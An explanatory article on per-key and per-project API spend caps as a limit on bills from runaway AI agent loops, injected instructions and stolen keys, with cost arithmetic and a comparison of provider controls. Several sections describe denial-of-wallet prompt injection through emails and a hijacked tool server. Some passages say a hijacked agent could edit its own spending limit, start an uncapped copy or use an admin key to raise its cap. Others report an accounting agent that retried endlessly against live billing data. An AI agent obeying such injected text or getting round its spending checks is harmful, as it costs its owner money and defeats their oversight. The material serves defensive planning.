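# Per-key API spend caps as a limit on the damage from runaway AI agents and injected instructions

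## What an API spend cap is

An API spend cap, or hard limit, is the amount of money a customer can spend before a provider of AI models refuses further requests. A customer's program uses the API (application programming interface) to send text to a model on the provider's servers and receive the model's answer, and every exchange adds to the customer's bill. Caps matter most for AI agents, programs in which a language model repeatedly chooses an action and carries it out with software tools, because an agent can make paid requests all night while nobody watches the total.

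Suppose a company runs an agent to read and sort its customers' email. The agent normally costs $5 a day, or $150 over a 30-day month. The company has set a monthly cap of $200.

### Tokens, keys and the agent loop

Providers charge by the token, a short piece of text that is often a word or part of one. OpenAI adds up separate charges for input tokens (the text sent to the model), cached input tokens (text its servers processed recently and can reuse), and output tokens (the text the model writes). For Claude Opus 5.5, a model meant for long-running agent work, Anthropic's *Pricing* lists $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. OpenAI charges $2 and $10 for GPT-6.2 Sol. At Anthropic's prices, the email agent's $5 would pay for 750,000 input tokens and 100,000 output tokens. An average web page is about 2,500 tokens, so the agent could read about 300 pages a day. Both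 companies charge extra for some tools, including $10 per thousand web searches.

An API key is a secret string that a program attaches to each request, and the provider charges the account the key belongs to. Anthropic's *API Key Best Practices* compares it to a credit card number, since anyone who obtains the key can run up charges in the owner's name. The provider cannot tell from a valid key whether a request came from the email agent, a faulty second copy of it or a stranger.

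An agent uses its key many times for one task. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The program sends the model a prompt containing the instructions and the task. The model replies with either a final answer or a request for a tool call, such as running a command. If it requests a tool, the program runs the tool, adds the output to the end of the prompt and sends the whole prompt again. If the email agent needs five model calls to deal with one complaint, the fifth call includes everything from the first four. Caching makes the repeated text much cheaper but not free. A cached input token for Opus 5.5 costs a twentieth of the normal price.

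This basic cycle does not track spending. It ends when the model returns a response with no tool call, and Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls before that happens.

### Runaway loops, injected instructions and stolen keys

In a runaway loop, the agent repeats paid calls without making progress. For example, if the mail server rejects the email agent's login, the model might keep requesting the same tool and getting the same error, sending a slightly longer prompt each time. An error that the programmer did not foresee can cause this without an attacker.

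Injected instructions come from outside. Tool output goes into the prompt, so the model receives whatever the agent reads as text, next to the owner's own instructions. A customer's email could tell the agent to research every company on a long list before replying. If the agent complies, it is following instructions that its user did not write, which is called prompt injection. The email agent reads messages from strangers all day, so anyone who knows the address can try this.

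A stolen key can cause damage even when no agent is involved. Developers often expose keys by accident in public code repositories, according to Anthropic, and anyone who copies one can send requests from their own machine. OpenAI lists unexpected charges, a depleted monthly quota and interrupted access among the possible consequences of a leaked key.

A cap works against all of these because it limits spending whatever the cause. Speechify's *Spend Limits*, the documentation of a speech-generation API, recommends its cap for leaked keys, runaway scripts and experimental integrations. A successful project can also run up a large bill. When OpenAI introduced monthly caps for projects, Willison (2024), in *OpenAI*, welcomed them because he could publish an odd public demo without going bankrupt if it went viral. However, a cap also stops useful work. If a holiday rush triples the company's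 mail, the agent costs $15 a day and reaches its $200 cap in under two weeks.

### Alerts, caps, rate limits and prepaid balances

Providers offer several controls that are easy to confuse. They differ in what happens when spending or traffic reaches the set amount.

| Control | What it measures | When the agent reaches it | The email agent in a runaway loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spend alert | Money spent this month | The provider sends a notification; requests continue | The owner gets a message and the bill keeps growing |
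| Spend cap (hard limit) | Money spent this month | The provider refuses requests until the month ends or someone raises the cap | It stops at about $200 |
| Rate limit | Requests or tokens per minute | The provider refuses requests for a short time, then accepts them again | It keeps spending, no faster than the limit allows |
| Prepaid balance | Money paid in advance | The provider refuses requests, unless automatic top-up buys more credit | It stops when the credit is gone, or does not stop |

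An alert helps only if someone acts on it. If the email agent starts looping late on a Friday, a warning at $160 may go unread until Monday. OpenAI's *Spend limits* recommends using alerts together with a hard limit, so that someone has time to investigate or raise the limit before traffic stops.

The cap limits the month's total bill, not the cost of a single incident. If the loop starts on the first of the month, it can use the whole $200, and the agent then stays off for the rest of the month unless someone raises the cap. If it starts on the 25th, after 24 days of normal use have cost $120, it can use only the remaining $80. OpenAI warns that a hard limit can interrupt production traffic and that spending can slightly exceed the limit because enforcement is not instantaneous.

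Providers enforce both rate limits and spend caps by refusing requests, often with the same error number (429), so the two are easy to confuse. Waiting a minute gets a customer past a rate limit but not past a cap. Rate limits also don't keep the bill small. According to Anthropic's *Rate limits*, the lowest standard tier allows 2 million input tokens and 400,000 output tokens a minute for Opus 5.5. Each of those amounts costs $8 at list price, so traffic at the full permitted speed costs $16 a minute and passes $200 in under 13 minutes. Over a 30-day month it would come to about $690,000. A single agent that waits for each answer would be far slower, but a large group of agents running in parallel, or a thief, might come close to that speed. A separate monthly cap of $500, set by Anthropic, would stop a customer on that tier before the bill grew that large.

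A prepaid balance without automatic top-up works as a rough cap. Anthropic's *How do I pay for my Claude API usage?* explains that customers who run out of credit cannot call the API until they add more. Automatic top-up removes that limit. Suppose the email agent's owner keeps $50 on account and has the provider restore the balance to $50 whenever it falls below $10. The runaway agent spends a little over $40, the provider charges the owner's card for the difference, and the agent carries on. After five rounds, the agent has spent more than $200, but the provider has had no reason to refuse a call because the balance never reached zero.

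This is a common arrangement. At OpenAI, top-up is on by default when a customer sets up billing, according to OpenAI's *Setting up and managing prepaid API billing*. Customers can limit how much the top-up buys in a month, but OpenAI adds that this "is not an API usage limit", because existing credit can still be spent and manual purchases don't count towards the limit. With $50 on account and a $150 top-up limit, the email agent's owner would have a ceiling of about $200, provided nobody bought credit manually. That ceiling would cover all the company's API use, so one looping agent could use up the credit of all the others.

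### Whose spending the cap counts

Every cap has a budget scope, which is the unit whose spending counts toward it. The scope may be a single key, but more often it is a project or workspace, two names for a compartment in a customer's account that holds keys, members and settings. The widest scope is the whole organisation.

The term "per-key cap" is therefore often imprecise. Speechify offers a limit on each key, but OpenAI's hard limits apply to a project or an organisation, and Anthropic's *Workspaces* and Mistral's *Manage Workspace usage and limits* describe monthly limits for a workspace. All the keys in a project or workspace share one budget.

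Whether the $200 cap applies to a single key or a whole project makes a large difference. Suppose the company adds three more agents, each also costing $5 a day, and puts all four keys in one project. Together they cost $600 in a normal month, so a $200 cap on the project would stop all four after ten days even if nothing had gone wrong. The company therefore raises the cap to $800. If the email agent then gets stuck in a loop on the first of the month, it can spend the entire $800, and the other three agents stop too. With a $200 cap on each key, the loop would cost $200 and the other agents would keep running. Putting each key in its own project gives the same protection, and is the usual approach with providers that have no per-key limits.

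Scopes can also overlap. At OpenAI, a request is subject to both the project's cap and the organisation's, so reaching either one blocks the project's requests.

### Where the limit sits

A limit on spending can sit in the agent's own code, in a gateway or with the provider.

The programmer adds a counter to the agent's code that sums the cost of each reply and ends the loop at a set amount, or counts the calls and ends it after a set number. The program can compare the cost with the progress of the task, check the sum before every call, and shut down in an orderly way by saving its work, leaving the remaining mail unread and reporting why it stopped. A refusal from the provider, by contrast, reaches the agent as an error in the middle of a task.

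A gateway is a server between the agent and the provider that forwards requests and can count and refuse them. Codex can work with one because its users can change the address it sends model requests to. Anthropic's *Claude apps gateway spend limits* describes a gateway that a company runs for its own developers. On each request, it checks what the developer has spent in the current day, week or month, and refuses the request if they are over the cap. By default, all traffic leaves this gateway under one shared credential, so the provider's bill does not show which developer spent what. Anthropic warns that without individual caps, one runaway group of agents could use up everything the organisation has committed to spend. A gateway can therefore track spending in smaller units than the provider does, but its caps can be misread. In Anthropic's gateway, a cap of $500 a month for the "organization"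 gives every developer $500, so forty developers could spend $20,000.

The provider's own cap covers every request made with a key in its scope, from whatever machine or program it comes.

A counter inside the agent is useful against ordinary mistakes, but it can fail along with the agent. If the program crashes and another process restarts it, a count held in memory resets to zero, so with a $200 limit and five restarts, the bill can approach $1,200. Two copies of the agent keep separate counts. The counting itself may also have a bug, for instance if a retry routine calls the model from code that the counter does not cover.

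A spending counter in the agent's own code is even less reliable against hijacking, because an agent following injected instructions may be able to change or bypass it. Codex has a tool for running commands on the user's computer, and other agents have similar ones. OpenAI advises developers to keep API keys in environment variables, which are settings that programs on a machine can read while they run. Unless a sandbox prevents it, an agent with such a tool could edit the file that holds its own limit, or start a second program that uses the same key and has no limit. A thief who has copied the key never runs the agent's code, so the counter doesn't record the thief's spending.

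A cap enforced on the provider's servers covers every request made with the key. A gateway gives the same protection only if requests cannot bypass it. If the email agent holds the provider's key, the agent, or anyone who steals the key from it, can call the provider directly, and the gateway won't count those requests. It is safer to keep the provider's key only in the gateway and give the agent a credential that works only there.

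Whether an outside limit holds also depends on who can change it. OpenAI customers need permission to manage an organisation's or project's settings to change its limits, and the command in OpenAI's *Spend Limit* that deletes an organisation's hard limit uses an admin key, which is separate from the ordinary keys that call models. Anthropic's gateway also requires administrator credentials to change its caps. If the email agent can read an admin key on the machine where it runs, or uses a browser where its owner is logged in to the billing page, it could raise or delete the $200 cap.

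## How loops and injected instructions run up a bill

Each call in a runaway loop costs more than the last because the agent resends its whole history every time, so the bill grows faster than the number of calls.

### The cost of a loop

Let P be the number of tokens in the first prompt, T the number that each step adds (the model's reply plus the tool's output), and N the number of calls. The first call sends P tokens, the second P + T, the third P + 2T, and the last P + (N − 1)T. Together they send

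N·P + T·N(N − 1)/2

input tokens. The left-hand term is the original prompt, sent N times. The right-hand term is the repeated history, which grows with the square of N and soon makes up nearly all of the bill. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Billable State*, use the same formula to explain how an attacker can inflate an agent's costs.

Suppose the email agent starts with a prompt of 5,000 tokens and adds 1,000 at each step. These are modest figures. Zhang and colleagues cite data from OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many models, in which the average sequence grew from under 2,000 tokens in late 2023 to over 5,400 in late 2025. At the Opus 5.5 price of $4 per million input tokens, a loop of 200 calls uses 20.9 million tokens and costs $83.60. A loop of 400 calls uses 81.8 million and costs $327.20, almost four times as much for twice the calls. Output adds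 little. If each reply has 200 tokens, 400 replies cost $1.60.

The burn rate, or money spent per minute, rises throughout. The first call costs 2 cents, the 200th costs 82 cents and the 400th costs $1.62. If each call takes ten seconds, the agent spends $68 in the first half hour and reaches its $200 cap 22 minutes later, on call 312. An alert at $160 would go out on call 279, leaving the owner five and a half minutes to act. Someone who sees a total of about $8 after ten minutes could easily think there is plenty of time.

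### Caching, context limits and compression

These sums assume the provider charges full price for every token. Caching and history compression lower the bill, as the table shows for the same loop.

| Calls | Input tokens | Full price | All repeated text cached | History condensed every 50 calls, no caching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.45 million | $21.80 | $1.49 | $11.80 |
| 200 | 20.9 million | $83.60 | $4.96 | $23.60 |
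| 400 | 81.8 million | $327.20 | $17.90 | $47.20 |
| 800 | 323.6 million | $1,294.40 | $67.78 | $94.40 |

The caching column shows a best case. It uses the Opus 5.5 price for cached input, a twentieth of the normal input price, and leaves out any extra charge for storing text in the cache. The discount applies only while the provider holds the earlier text and the beginning of the prompt stays the same. A program that puts the current time at the top of each prompt would lose most of the discount. Even with perfect caching, the cost grows with the square of the number of calls, and doubling them from 400 to 800 multiplies the bill by 3.8.

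A context limit, the longest prompt that a model accepts, eventually interrupts this growth. With a limit of 200,000 tokens, the email agent's 197th call would be too long. If the program then crashes, the loop ends, having cost about $80. If the program drops the oldest text and carries on, each further call costs up to 80 cents, and at six calls a minute the agent spends up to $288 an hour for as long as it runs. A limit of a million tokens makes bigger tasks possible, but it would also let a stuck agent make 996 calls and spend about $2,000 before reaching the limit.

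Compression replaces the old history with a summary. In the last column of the table, the program does this after every 50 calls and starts again from a prompt of about 5,000 tokens. The bill then grows in proportion to the number of calls, because the prompt never gets very long. These figures ignore the length of the summary and the cost of writing it.

Zhang and colleagues measured the effect by running agents with two providers under three policies: keeping the full history, deleting it or compressing it. Keeping it raised the average cost of a session by 21.2% to 35.9%. The difference is much smaller than in the table, probably because the cost figures include caching discounts and because ordinary tasks end long before a runaway loop would. Deleting the history kept costs low, but the agents completed only 2 of the 12 tasks that depended on earlier results with either provider. With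 compression, they completed 10 with one provider and 11 with the other.

Compression makes each round of a loop cheaper but doesn't stop the loop. If the summary leaves out the failed attempts, the model might try them again.

### Parallel sub-agents

Some agents hand parts of a task to sub-agents, each with its own prompt and its own calls. If the email agent starts ten sub-agents and each gets stuck for 200 calls, the bill is ten times $83.60, or $836. If each of those ten could start ten more, there would be 110 sub-agents in total.

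Splitting a finite job among sub-agents can save money. Ten sub-agents that make 20 calls each cost $11.60 in total, against $83.60 for one agent that makes all 200 calls, because each sub-agent's history stays short. A runaway loop has no fixed number of calls, so more agents just spend money faster. Ten agents, each making six calls a minute, would reach the $200 cap in 16 minutes, while one agent at the same rate would take 52.

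### A catalogue of real overruns

The formula describes one kind of failure. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) gives a wider view, with 63 confirmed incidents of overspending from 21 open-source projects for building or running agents. The reports date from 2023 to April 2026.

Khan, an independent researcher who also built and tested a budget control, looked for projects on the code-sharing site GitHub with at least 1,000 stars, a rough measure of popularity. Each also needed either a budget setting or a bug report with a complaint about excessive spending in its title. Khan then searched the bug reports for terms such as "budget", "infinite loop" and "runaway". For part of the search, a language model narrowed the results before a person read them. An entry stayed in the catalogue if it gave a loss in dollars or tokens, described a specific fault, or showed that the project's maintainers had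 acknowledged the problem.

This produced 110 entries: the 63 incidents, 28 cases in which maintainers acknowledged that a budget control was missing or broken, 14 requests for such a control and 5 borderline cases. Khan sorted all 110 into eight groups by cause.

| Cause | Entries | Projects affected |
|---|---|---|
| Retry loops | 27 | 12 |
| Missing or wrong cost records | 22 | 9 |
| Growing prompts | 13 | 7 |
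| Growing stored data | 13 | 5 |
| No working budget control | 12 | 6 |
| Work handed to several agents | 11 | 6 |
| Provider settings silently dropped | 6 | 3 |
| Images and other media | 6 | 2 |

One user of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, spent $235 in four days when the program got stuck in a loop while compressing its history, a step meant to keep prompts short. The developers fixed that bug within two days of the report, but a second, similar report mentions at least ten others filed between August and December 2025.

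In Mastra, a framework for building agents, the expense came from a component that uses a model to track the agent's work. It sent up to 2 million tokens in a single call, which would cost $8 at $4 per million. Another entry describes an image that a program had converted into text, which exceeded the model's context limit 31 times over. Both problems can become expensive without hundreds of calls, so a limit on the number of calls would do little about them.

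One user of Danswer, an open-source tool for searching company documents, reported the largest loss in the catalogue, about $2,150. Most of the catalogue's monetary total comes from that report.

Developers sometimes let prompts grow deliberately. A maintainer of smolagents, a framework from Hugging Face, said the team chose not to shorten the record of an agent's steps because doing so would cause errors that nobody notices. That choice is reasonable, since agents did so badly without their history in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, but it means some other control has to limit the cost of a loop. The 22 entries on cost records also suggest that it is risky to rely on a counter in the agent's own code, because the counter cannot stop the agent at $200 if it never receives the right costs.

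Khan points out that a working cap limits the loss in all eight groups, whatever the cause, but does not repair the faults. Developers tended to fix faults quickly after a complaint, often within a day or two, but Khan found no case in which they prevented overruns before at least one user had paid for one.

### How far to trust the counts

A second person labelled the entries without having seen Khan's decisions. Khan reports a Cohen's kappa of 0.837 for the four main labels (fixed bug, unfixed bug, maintainer's statement and feature request). Kappa is 1 when two people always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance. The two disagreed on 12 of 113 ratings.

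Agreement on the eight causes was only 0.44. The two people agreed fairly well about which entries involved missing or wrong cost records (0.78) and media (0.65), but much less about the rest, which is unsurprising because the causes overlap. A retry loop makes the prompt longer with every attempt, so one person could reasonably file an incident under retry loops and another under growing prompts. Khan calls the grouping exploratory, and the exact numbers in the table, including the ranking of retry loops first, deserve little weight.

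The figure of 63 is also less certain than the 0.837 suggests, because Khan separated confirmed incidents from gaps and requests in a further step that does not match the four labels both people applied. The paper warns that the line between an incident and a feature request depends on convention. A user who asks "Can we control X?" may be reporting a loss or asking for a new setting.

None of this shows how often agents overspend. Khan chose projects partly because they had shown signs of budget trouble, and the catalogue doesn't count the agents that ran without such trouble. It also leaves out closed products and incidents that companies didn't disclose. Popular projects attract more bug reports than obscure ones, and the LangChain family of tools alone accounts for 33 of the 110 entries. Annual entries rose from 18 in 2023 to 52 in 2025, but the use of agents also grew, and Khan doesn't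 treat the rise as a sign that the problem is getting worse.

As a check, Khan chose 20 popular agent projects without first searching for budget problems. A single reviewer read 186 of their bug reports, judging most by the title and first comment alone, and found possible overruns in 12 of the projects. This makes it more believable that overruns happen in many unrelated projects, but it doesn't measure how likely a given deployment is to have one.

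### The accounting agent

The losses in Khan's catalogue are small compared with a case in *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report by Mandiant, Google's security consultancy. According to Help Net Security's summary of the report, *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (2026), an accounting agent went into a runaway loop without being attacked and made more than 15,000 expensive API calls in less than an hour. It ran up about $50,000 in cloud charges and disrupted business transactions in progress.

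Churchill (2026) gives a more detailed account in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*, on the blog of Workloft, a company that runs its own agents. In this version, a financial-services company used the agent to resolve discrepancies in its accounts. The agent found a corrupted empty value, and the tool it called to format the record failed. The agent kept trying to correct the record instead of stopping or asking a person for help. It could also read and write to the company's billing databases directly, so a fault in one record affected live transactions.

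The two totals imply an average of about $3.33 per call, at least 250 calls a minute and spending of at least $833 a minute. Anthropic's lowest tier allows $16 a minute for Opus 5.5, less than a fiftieth of that spending. At $4 per million tokens, $3.33 would pay for a prompt of more than 800,000 tokens, and an agent that waits for each answer could hardly send four of those every second. It is more likely that the agent made many calls at once or that the charges included paid services other than the model, but the published accounts don't show which.

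Churchill argues that the company needed a limit checked before each call, because a dashboard or alert only reports money already spent. The spending rate supports this argument, since at $833 a minute the agent would have used up a $200 budget in about 14 seconds, faster than anyone could read an alert and act on it. A delay in enforcing a cap would also have been expensive, at another $833 for each minute.

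### Raising the bill through a tool result

Attackers can cause similar losses deliberately. Thieves with stolen access to AI models have run up bills of as much as $1 million, according to Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026). An attacker without a key can also run up a bill by controlling a tool that the agent already uses. An attack meant to make the victim pay for useless or unwanted computation is called denial of wallet.

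Suppose the email agent looks up senders in an outside company directory, and an attacker takes over the directory's server. When the agent sends an ordinary query, the server returns a correctly formatted answer padded with plausible material and a suggestion to check one more thing. The program adds all of it to the prompt, and the provider charges for it again in every later call. The attacker never sees the key and needs no access to the company's computers, because the agent makes the expensive requests itself with a valid key.

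The attacker can increase the tokens added per step (T), the number of calls (N), or both. With 1,000 tokens added per step, a task of 20 calls costs $1.16 in input. If the directory's answers raise that to 5,000 tokens per step, the same 20 calls cost $4.20. If the suggestions for further checks also double the number of calls, the cost rises to $16.40, about 14 times the original.

A tool can also prompt the model to write long analyses, and each output token from Opus 5.5 costs five times as much as an input token. Khan notes that providers also bill for the hidden reasoning some models produce before they answer, and that a program's limit on answer length may not cover that reasoning.

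Zhang and colleagues stress that a denial-of-wallet attack can leave the agent's task unchanged, whereas injected instructions are usually pictured as diverting the agent to a different task. The agent may go on doing what its owner asked, and its answer may be relevant and contain nothing that looks malicious, but the work costs far too much. A filter that looks for attempts to hijack the agent could therefore miss the attack. Some of the attacks in their study also began with short answers and lengthened them later, which would get past a monitor that checks only the start of a session.

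### What the attack measurements mean

To measure the damage, Zhang and colleagues ran 243 tests on models from six families. In the most extreme session, the total input was 14,293 times the input of the first call. Of the 69 attack sessions they priced at the providers' list prices, 51 cost more than 10 cents. The most expensive cost $3.40, compared with 2.5 cents for the most expensive session without an attack.

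The sum of money is small despite the 14,293-fold multiplier because the multiplier compares a session with its own first call, which may be very short. If the first call contained 100 tokens, 14,293 times as many would be about 1.4 million, which would cost less than $6 at $4 per million.

A runaway loop can produce a similar multiplier without an attacker. The email agent's total input is 4,180 times its first prompt after 200 calls and 16,360 times after 400. If the first prompt had 500 tokens instead of 5,000, the multiplier after 200 calls would rise to 40,000, but the bill would fall from $83.60 to $80. The price of a session is therefore more useful than the multiplier for choosing a spend cap. The worst attack session cost 136 times as much as the worst normal one.

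Other studies report much lower multipliers, though they count different things. Zhang and colleagues cite *Beyond Max Tokens*, which found that attacks through chains of tool calls made models produce up to 658 times as many output tokens as in normal runs. *Overthinking* found increases of up to 142 times when tools made an agent loop. *Clawdrain* tested a malicious add-on for OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a realistic setup with a paid API, and measured an increase of 6 to 7 times, or about 9 times in the most expensive failure.

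These figures have different baselines, so they do not rank the attacks by severity. A comparison with a normal run shows how much extra the victim pays, whereas the 14,293 figure mostly reflects how far a session grew from a short beginning. *Clawdrain* reports the smallest figure, but its realistic setup may make it the most relevant to someone who runs such an agent. At 7 times its normal cost, the email agent would spend $35 a day and reach its $200 cap in less than six days.

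Vulnerable agents don't seem to be rare. Zhang and colleagues also describe AgentDoS, a study that used automated testing on 20 open-source agents and found 36 flaws in 16 of them that could be used to exhaust an agent's resources.

A loss of $3.40 becomes serious when it happens in every session. If the email agent handles 100 messages a day and loses that amount each time it consults the compromised directory, once per message, it will use up its $200 monthly cap by the 59th message on the first day.

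## Which spending limits providers offer

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all let customers cap monthly spending on AI models, but none offers a separate cap for an ordinary API key. OpenAI and Google cap spending by project, and Anthropic caps it by workspace. A company that wants a $200 budget for its email agent must either give the agent its own project or workspace or use a gateway that tracks spending by agent or task, as some do. Amazon announced dollar budgets in December 2026, while Microsoft spreads its controls across several products.

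Google has two separate spend caps. *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs* (Stephen and Babar, 2026) announces one for projects in AI Studio, Google's website for developers who use its Gemini models. Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets* describes the other, which customers set in Cloud Billing, the payment system for Google's cloud services.

| Cap | Scope | Period | At the limit | Stated delay | How service resumes |
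|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI hard limit | A project or the whole organisation | Month | OpenAI refuses requests, if the customer has switched enforcement on | "Not instantaneous", no figure | At the next monthly cycle, or after someone raises or removes the limit |
| Anthropic workspace limit | One workspace | Month | Spending stops | None stated | Not stated |
| Anthropic user limit | One user, in the Claude Code workspace only | Month | Spending stops | None stated | Not stated |
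| Google AI Studio cap | One project's use of the Gemini API | Month | Google blocks the Gemini API for the project | About 10 minutes | Not stated; the owner can change or disable the cap |
| Google Cloud Billing cap | One service in one project | Calendar month | Google pauses new use of the service | Not instant, no figure | On the first of the next month, or after someone lifts the cap; full recovery can take an hour |

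### OpenAI

OpenAI refuses requests over a customer's monthly spend limit only if the customer also turns on a setting called "Enforce a hard limit". If the email agent's owner sets a $200 limit and leaves that setting off, the agent can still spend $2,000.

When OpenAI refuses a request, the error code shows which limit the customer has reached. Separate codes cover a project's hard limit, the organisation's hard limit, an empty prepaid balance and the monthly usage limit that OpenAI assigns to every organisation. OpenAI's *Troubleshooting API usage and spend limits* advises customers to read the code before changing settings, because retrying won't restore access in any of these cases. A program that checks only the error number, not the code, could keep retrying for the rest of the month.

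The usage limit that OpenAI assigns is a poor substitute for a budget. It depends on the organisation's tier, and OpenAI announced in October that it had cut the number of tiers from five to three (*Changelog*, 2026). OpenAI moves customers up a tier automatically as their credit purchases add up. Credit bought through automatic top-up presumably counts as a purchase, so a runaway agent could help raise the limit that would otherwise have stopped it.

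Hard limits apply only to monthly spending. Customers can also set the organisation's limit through OpenAI's administration API, which accepts only "month" as the interval and only US dollars as the currency. The email agent's owner therefore can't have OpenAI stop the agent once it has spent $10 in a day.

Since 4 August 2026, customers have been able to break down their costs by API key. A company whose four agents share one project, and therefore one budget, can at least see how much each agent spent.

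### How OpenAI's limits changed

Within about two years, OpenAI offered hard limits, apparently withdrew them and then reintroduced them. When it launched monthly caps for projects in May 2024, it promised on the settings page that "subsequent API requests will be rejected" after the limit, as Willison recorded at the time.

In 2025, customers began to report that the caps had become alerts. In *Monthly Budget Limit Silently removed*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, users complained that the organisation's limit had changed in this way without notice. One user thought that a project could still have a real limit, but a later thread, *Project limits not being respected*, suggests that this did not last. A customer with dozens of projects set a $1 budget on a test project and spent past it. OpenAI sent a warning email, but the calls kept working. The customer said that OpenAI's support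 staff then confirmed that project limits only triggered notifications and that the documentation was wrong.

Another forum thread, *How to Set Billing Limits and Restrict Model Usage for a Project*, describes project budgets as "soft spending thresholds", with requests continuing after the limit. In October 2025, ea016 pointed out in *Tell HN*, a post on the technology forum Hacker News, that a customer on OpenAI's highest tier could therefore no longer cap the loss from a stolen key below the tier's own limit of $200,000 a month.

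Reports from spring 2026 conflict on whether OpenAI's spending caps had been working. In *Per project and per organization spending limits buttons missing*, a customer reported that a project had spent $1,800 on a $1,000 cap while the dashboard still showed it in green. The customer said caps had worked until five days earlier, usually stopping a project a few dollars over its limit. Another user replied that OpenAI had not had a working hard limit for about a year. A third agreed with the customer and recalled the caps stopping even requests waiting in a batch.

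These memories could all be accurate if OpenAI changed different accounts at different times, but nothing OpenAI published then settles the matter. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) doesn't mention the removal of a hard limit in its April and May entries. The closest entry, from 26 May, announces a way to manage "spend alerts" programmatically. Outsiders were confused too, and in March the trade publication PPC Land (2026) still described OpenAI's monthly budgets as caps that halt access.

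On 22 July 2026, OpenAI announced in its changelog that it had "added" hard spend limits for organisations and projects, which block requests once recorded spending reaches the cap. The entry presents the limits as new and doesn't mention the earlier caps. The changelog lists no further changes to the new limits up to 5 November.

A customer who set a project cap in 2024 and never looked at it again may therefore have had only an alert for a year or more. The $1 experiment from the forum is a cheap way to check. GPT-6.1 Sol costs $2 per million input tokens, so half a million tokens will reach a $1 limit, and the owner can then see whether OpenAI refuses further requests.

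### Anthropic

Anthropic lets customers set a monthly spend limit for each workspace, as long as it is lower than the organisation's own limit. An organisation can have up to 100 workspaces by default, so the company with four agents could give each one a workspace and a $200 cap. A company with several hundred agents would have to put several in each workspace or ask Anthropic for more workspaces.

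The Claude Code workspace is the one exception to workspace-wide budgets. Anthropic creates it automatically when the first employee signs in to Claude Code through the company's developer account, and gives each person who signs in their own key. Administrators can set a monthly limit for each user, which comes close to a per-key cap. This doesn't help with the email agent, because customers can't create keys in that workspace themselves.

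Some newer Anthropic keys do not belong to a single workspace. A program using one chooses a workspace with each request, so the key can draw on more than one budget.

Anthropic publishes less about its caps than OpenAI or Google. Its guide to workspaces explains where to set the limit but not how long enforcement is delayed or whether raising the limit restores service immediately. A company that depends on an agent would do well to find out with a small test budget before the agent reaches its cap in production.

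### Google

Google introduced spending caps in AI Studio on 16 March 2026. Each cap covers one project's spending on the Gemini API and applies every month until someone changes or disables it. Stephen and Babar say that the cap has a delay of about ten minutes and that customers are responsible for anything they spend over it in that time. Google also sets a monthly maximum for the customer's whole billing account, which applies independently of any project cap and rises as the customer moves up Google's usage tiers.

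Developers had wanted a spending cap for years, and an incident in August 2025 showed the risk of not having one. According to PPC Land, Google charged Gemini customers for images they had never generated because of an error in its pricing settings. One developer reported charges of more than $70,000, and Google promised to refund the false charges. PPC Land argues that a $100 cap would have halted the billing before it became a crisis. That is plausible, although a cap would also have cut off customers who had done nothing wrong. It also might not have stopped every charge, since one developer's bill rose by another $200 in the 20 minutes after they deleted every key.

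Cloud Billing caps are available for more products, but each cap applies to only one service in one project. The eligible services are the Gemini API, the Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform (formerly Vertex AI), and two services that run customers' own programs, Cloud Run and Cloud Run functions. If the email agent's program runs on Cloud Run and calls a model through the Gemini API, a $200 cap on the Gemini API doesn't limit the Cloud Run charges. With a second $200 cap on Cloud Run, the agent can spend $400 in total. Google doesn't offer a single cap that covers several services or projects.

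The amount that counts towards the cap can also differ from the amount on the bill. Google Cloud usually estimates spending at list price, before discounts and credits, so that it can act faster. For a customer with a 20% discount, a $200 cap would take effect when the actual charges reached $160.

When spending passes the cap, Google pauses new use of the service and lets requests already in progress finish. The service returns on the first of the next month, or sooner if someone lifts the cap by hand. A lifted cap will not take effect again that month unless someone also raises its amount.

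Suppose the email agent reaches its $200 cap on the 12th, and its owner lifts the cap, assuming that the company has been getting more mail than usual. If the agent is actually stuck in a loop, it can now spend without limit until the end of the month. The budget list still shows $200, and the only sign of the change is the status "Lifted" beside it.

If the owner wants to allow another $50, the safe course is to lift the cap and immediately raise the amount to $250. The owner has to lift the cap first because Google doesn't allow changes to a cap while it is blocking a service. At OpenAI, the owner only has to change $200 to $250, and the hard limit stays in force throughout.

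Google also deletes a project's Cloud Billing caps when someone moves the project to a different billing account. If a cap was blocking a service at the time, the service starts running and costing money again. The owner has to recreate the caps.

A project can have one Gemini API cap in AI Studio and another in Cloud Billing. Whichever system receives the cost data first blocks the Gemini API for the whole project, so setting both does no harm.

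### Amazon

For most of 2026, a company that used models through Bedrock, the model service of Amazon Web Services (AWS), had to build its own spending cap. *How to Enforce Per-User Spending Limits on Amazon Bedrock*, a guide on AWS's question-and-answer site, re:Post, explains that AWS had no built-in cap for each user. From April 2026, AWS could show what each user had spent, but it couldn't warn anyone or stop the spending based on those figures. A related re:Post guide tells companies to set up a budget for each team and attach an action that enforces it.

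In August 2026, AWS added controls to Bedrock AgentCore, its set of services for building and running agents. AWS's *Control agent behaviors and cost beyond a single action* (2026) describes an agent that retries a failing tool all night, and proposes rate limits as the remedy. A company can limit the number of requests, tokens and open connections for each user of the AgentCore gateway. All three limits are useful because an agent can waste money in different ways. For example, a retry loop sends many requests, while a long piece of reasoning may use many tokens in only a few requests.

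The gateway applies these limits, which AWS calls ceilings, to traffic per second or per minute rather than to dollars, so they are not spend caps. Suppose the company limits the email agent to 100,000 tokens a minute. At $4 per million tokens, a loop running at that limit would cost 40 cents a minute, or $24 an hour. Someone would have plenty of time to notice, but if nobody stopped the loop, it would cost $17,280 over a 30-day month.

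The rate limits are more useful as an emergency stop. According to AWS's *Add rate limits to a gateway*, an administrator can block all of a user's traffic by setting that user's rate to zero, and the change takes effect within 30 seconds. AWS warns against relying on rate limits alone for security, because by default the gateway lets requests through if the rate-limit service is down.

Other AgentCore controls come closer to a budget. In AgentCore's ready-made program for running agents, AWS lets customers limit the steps, running time and tokens for each run. A token limit roughly caps the cost when the price is known. With a limit of 1 million tokens at Opus 5.5 prices, one run of the email agent could cost up to $4 if every token were input, or up to $20 if every token were output.

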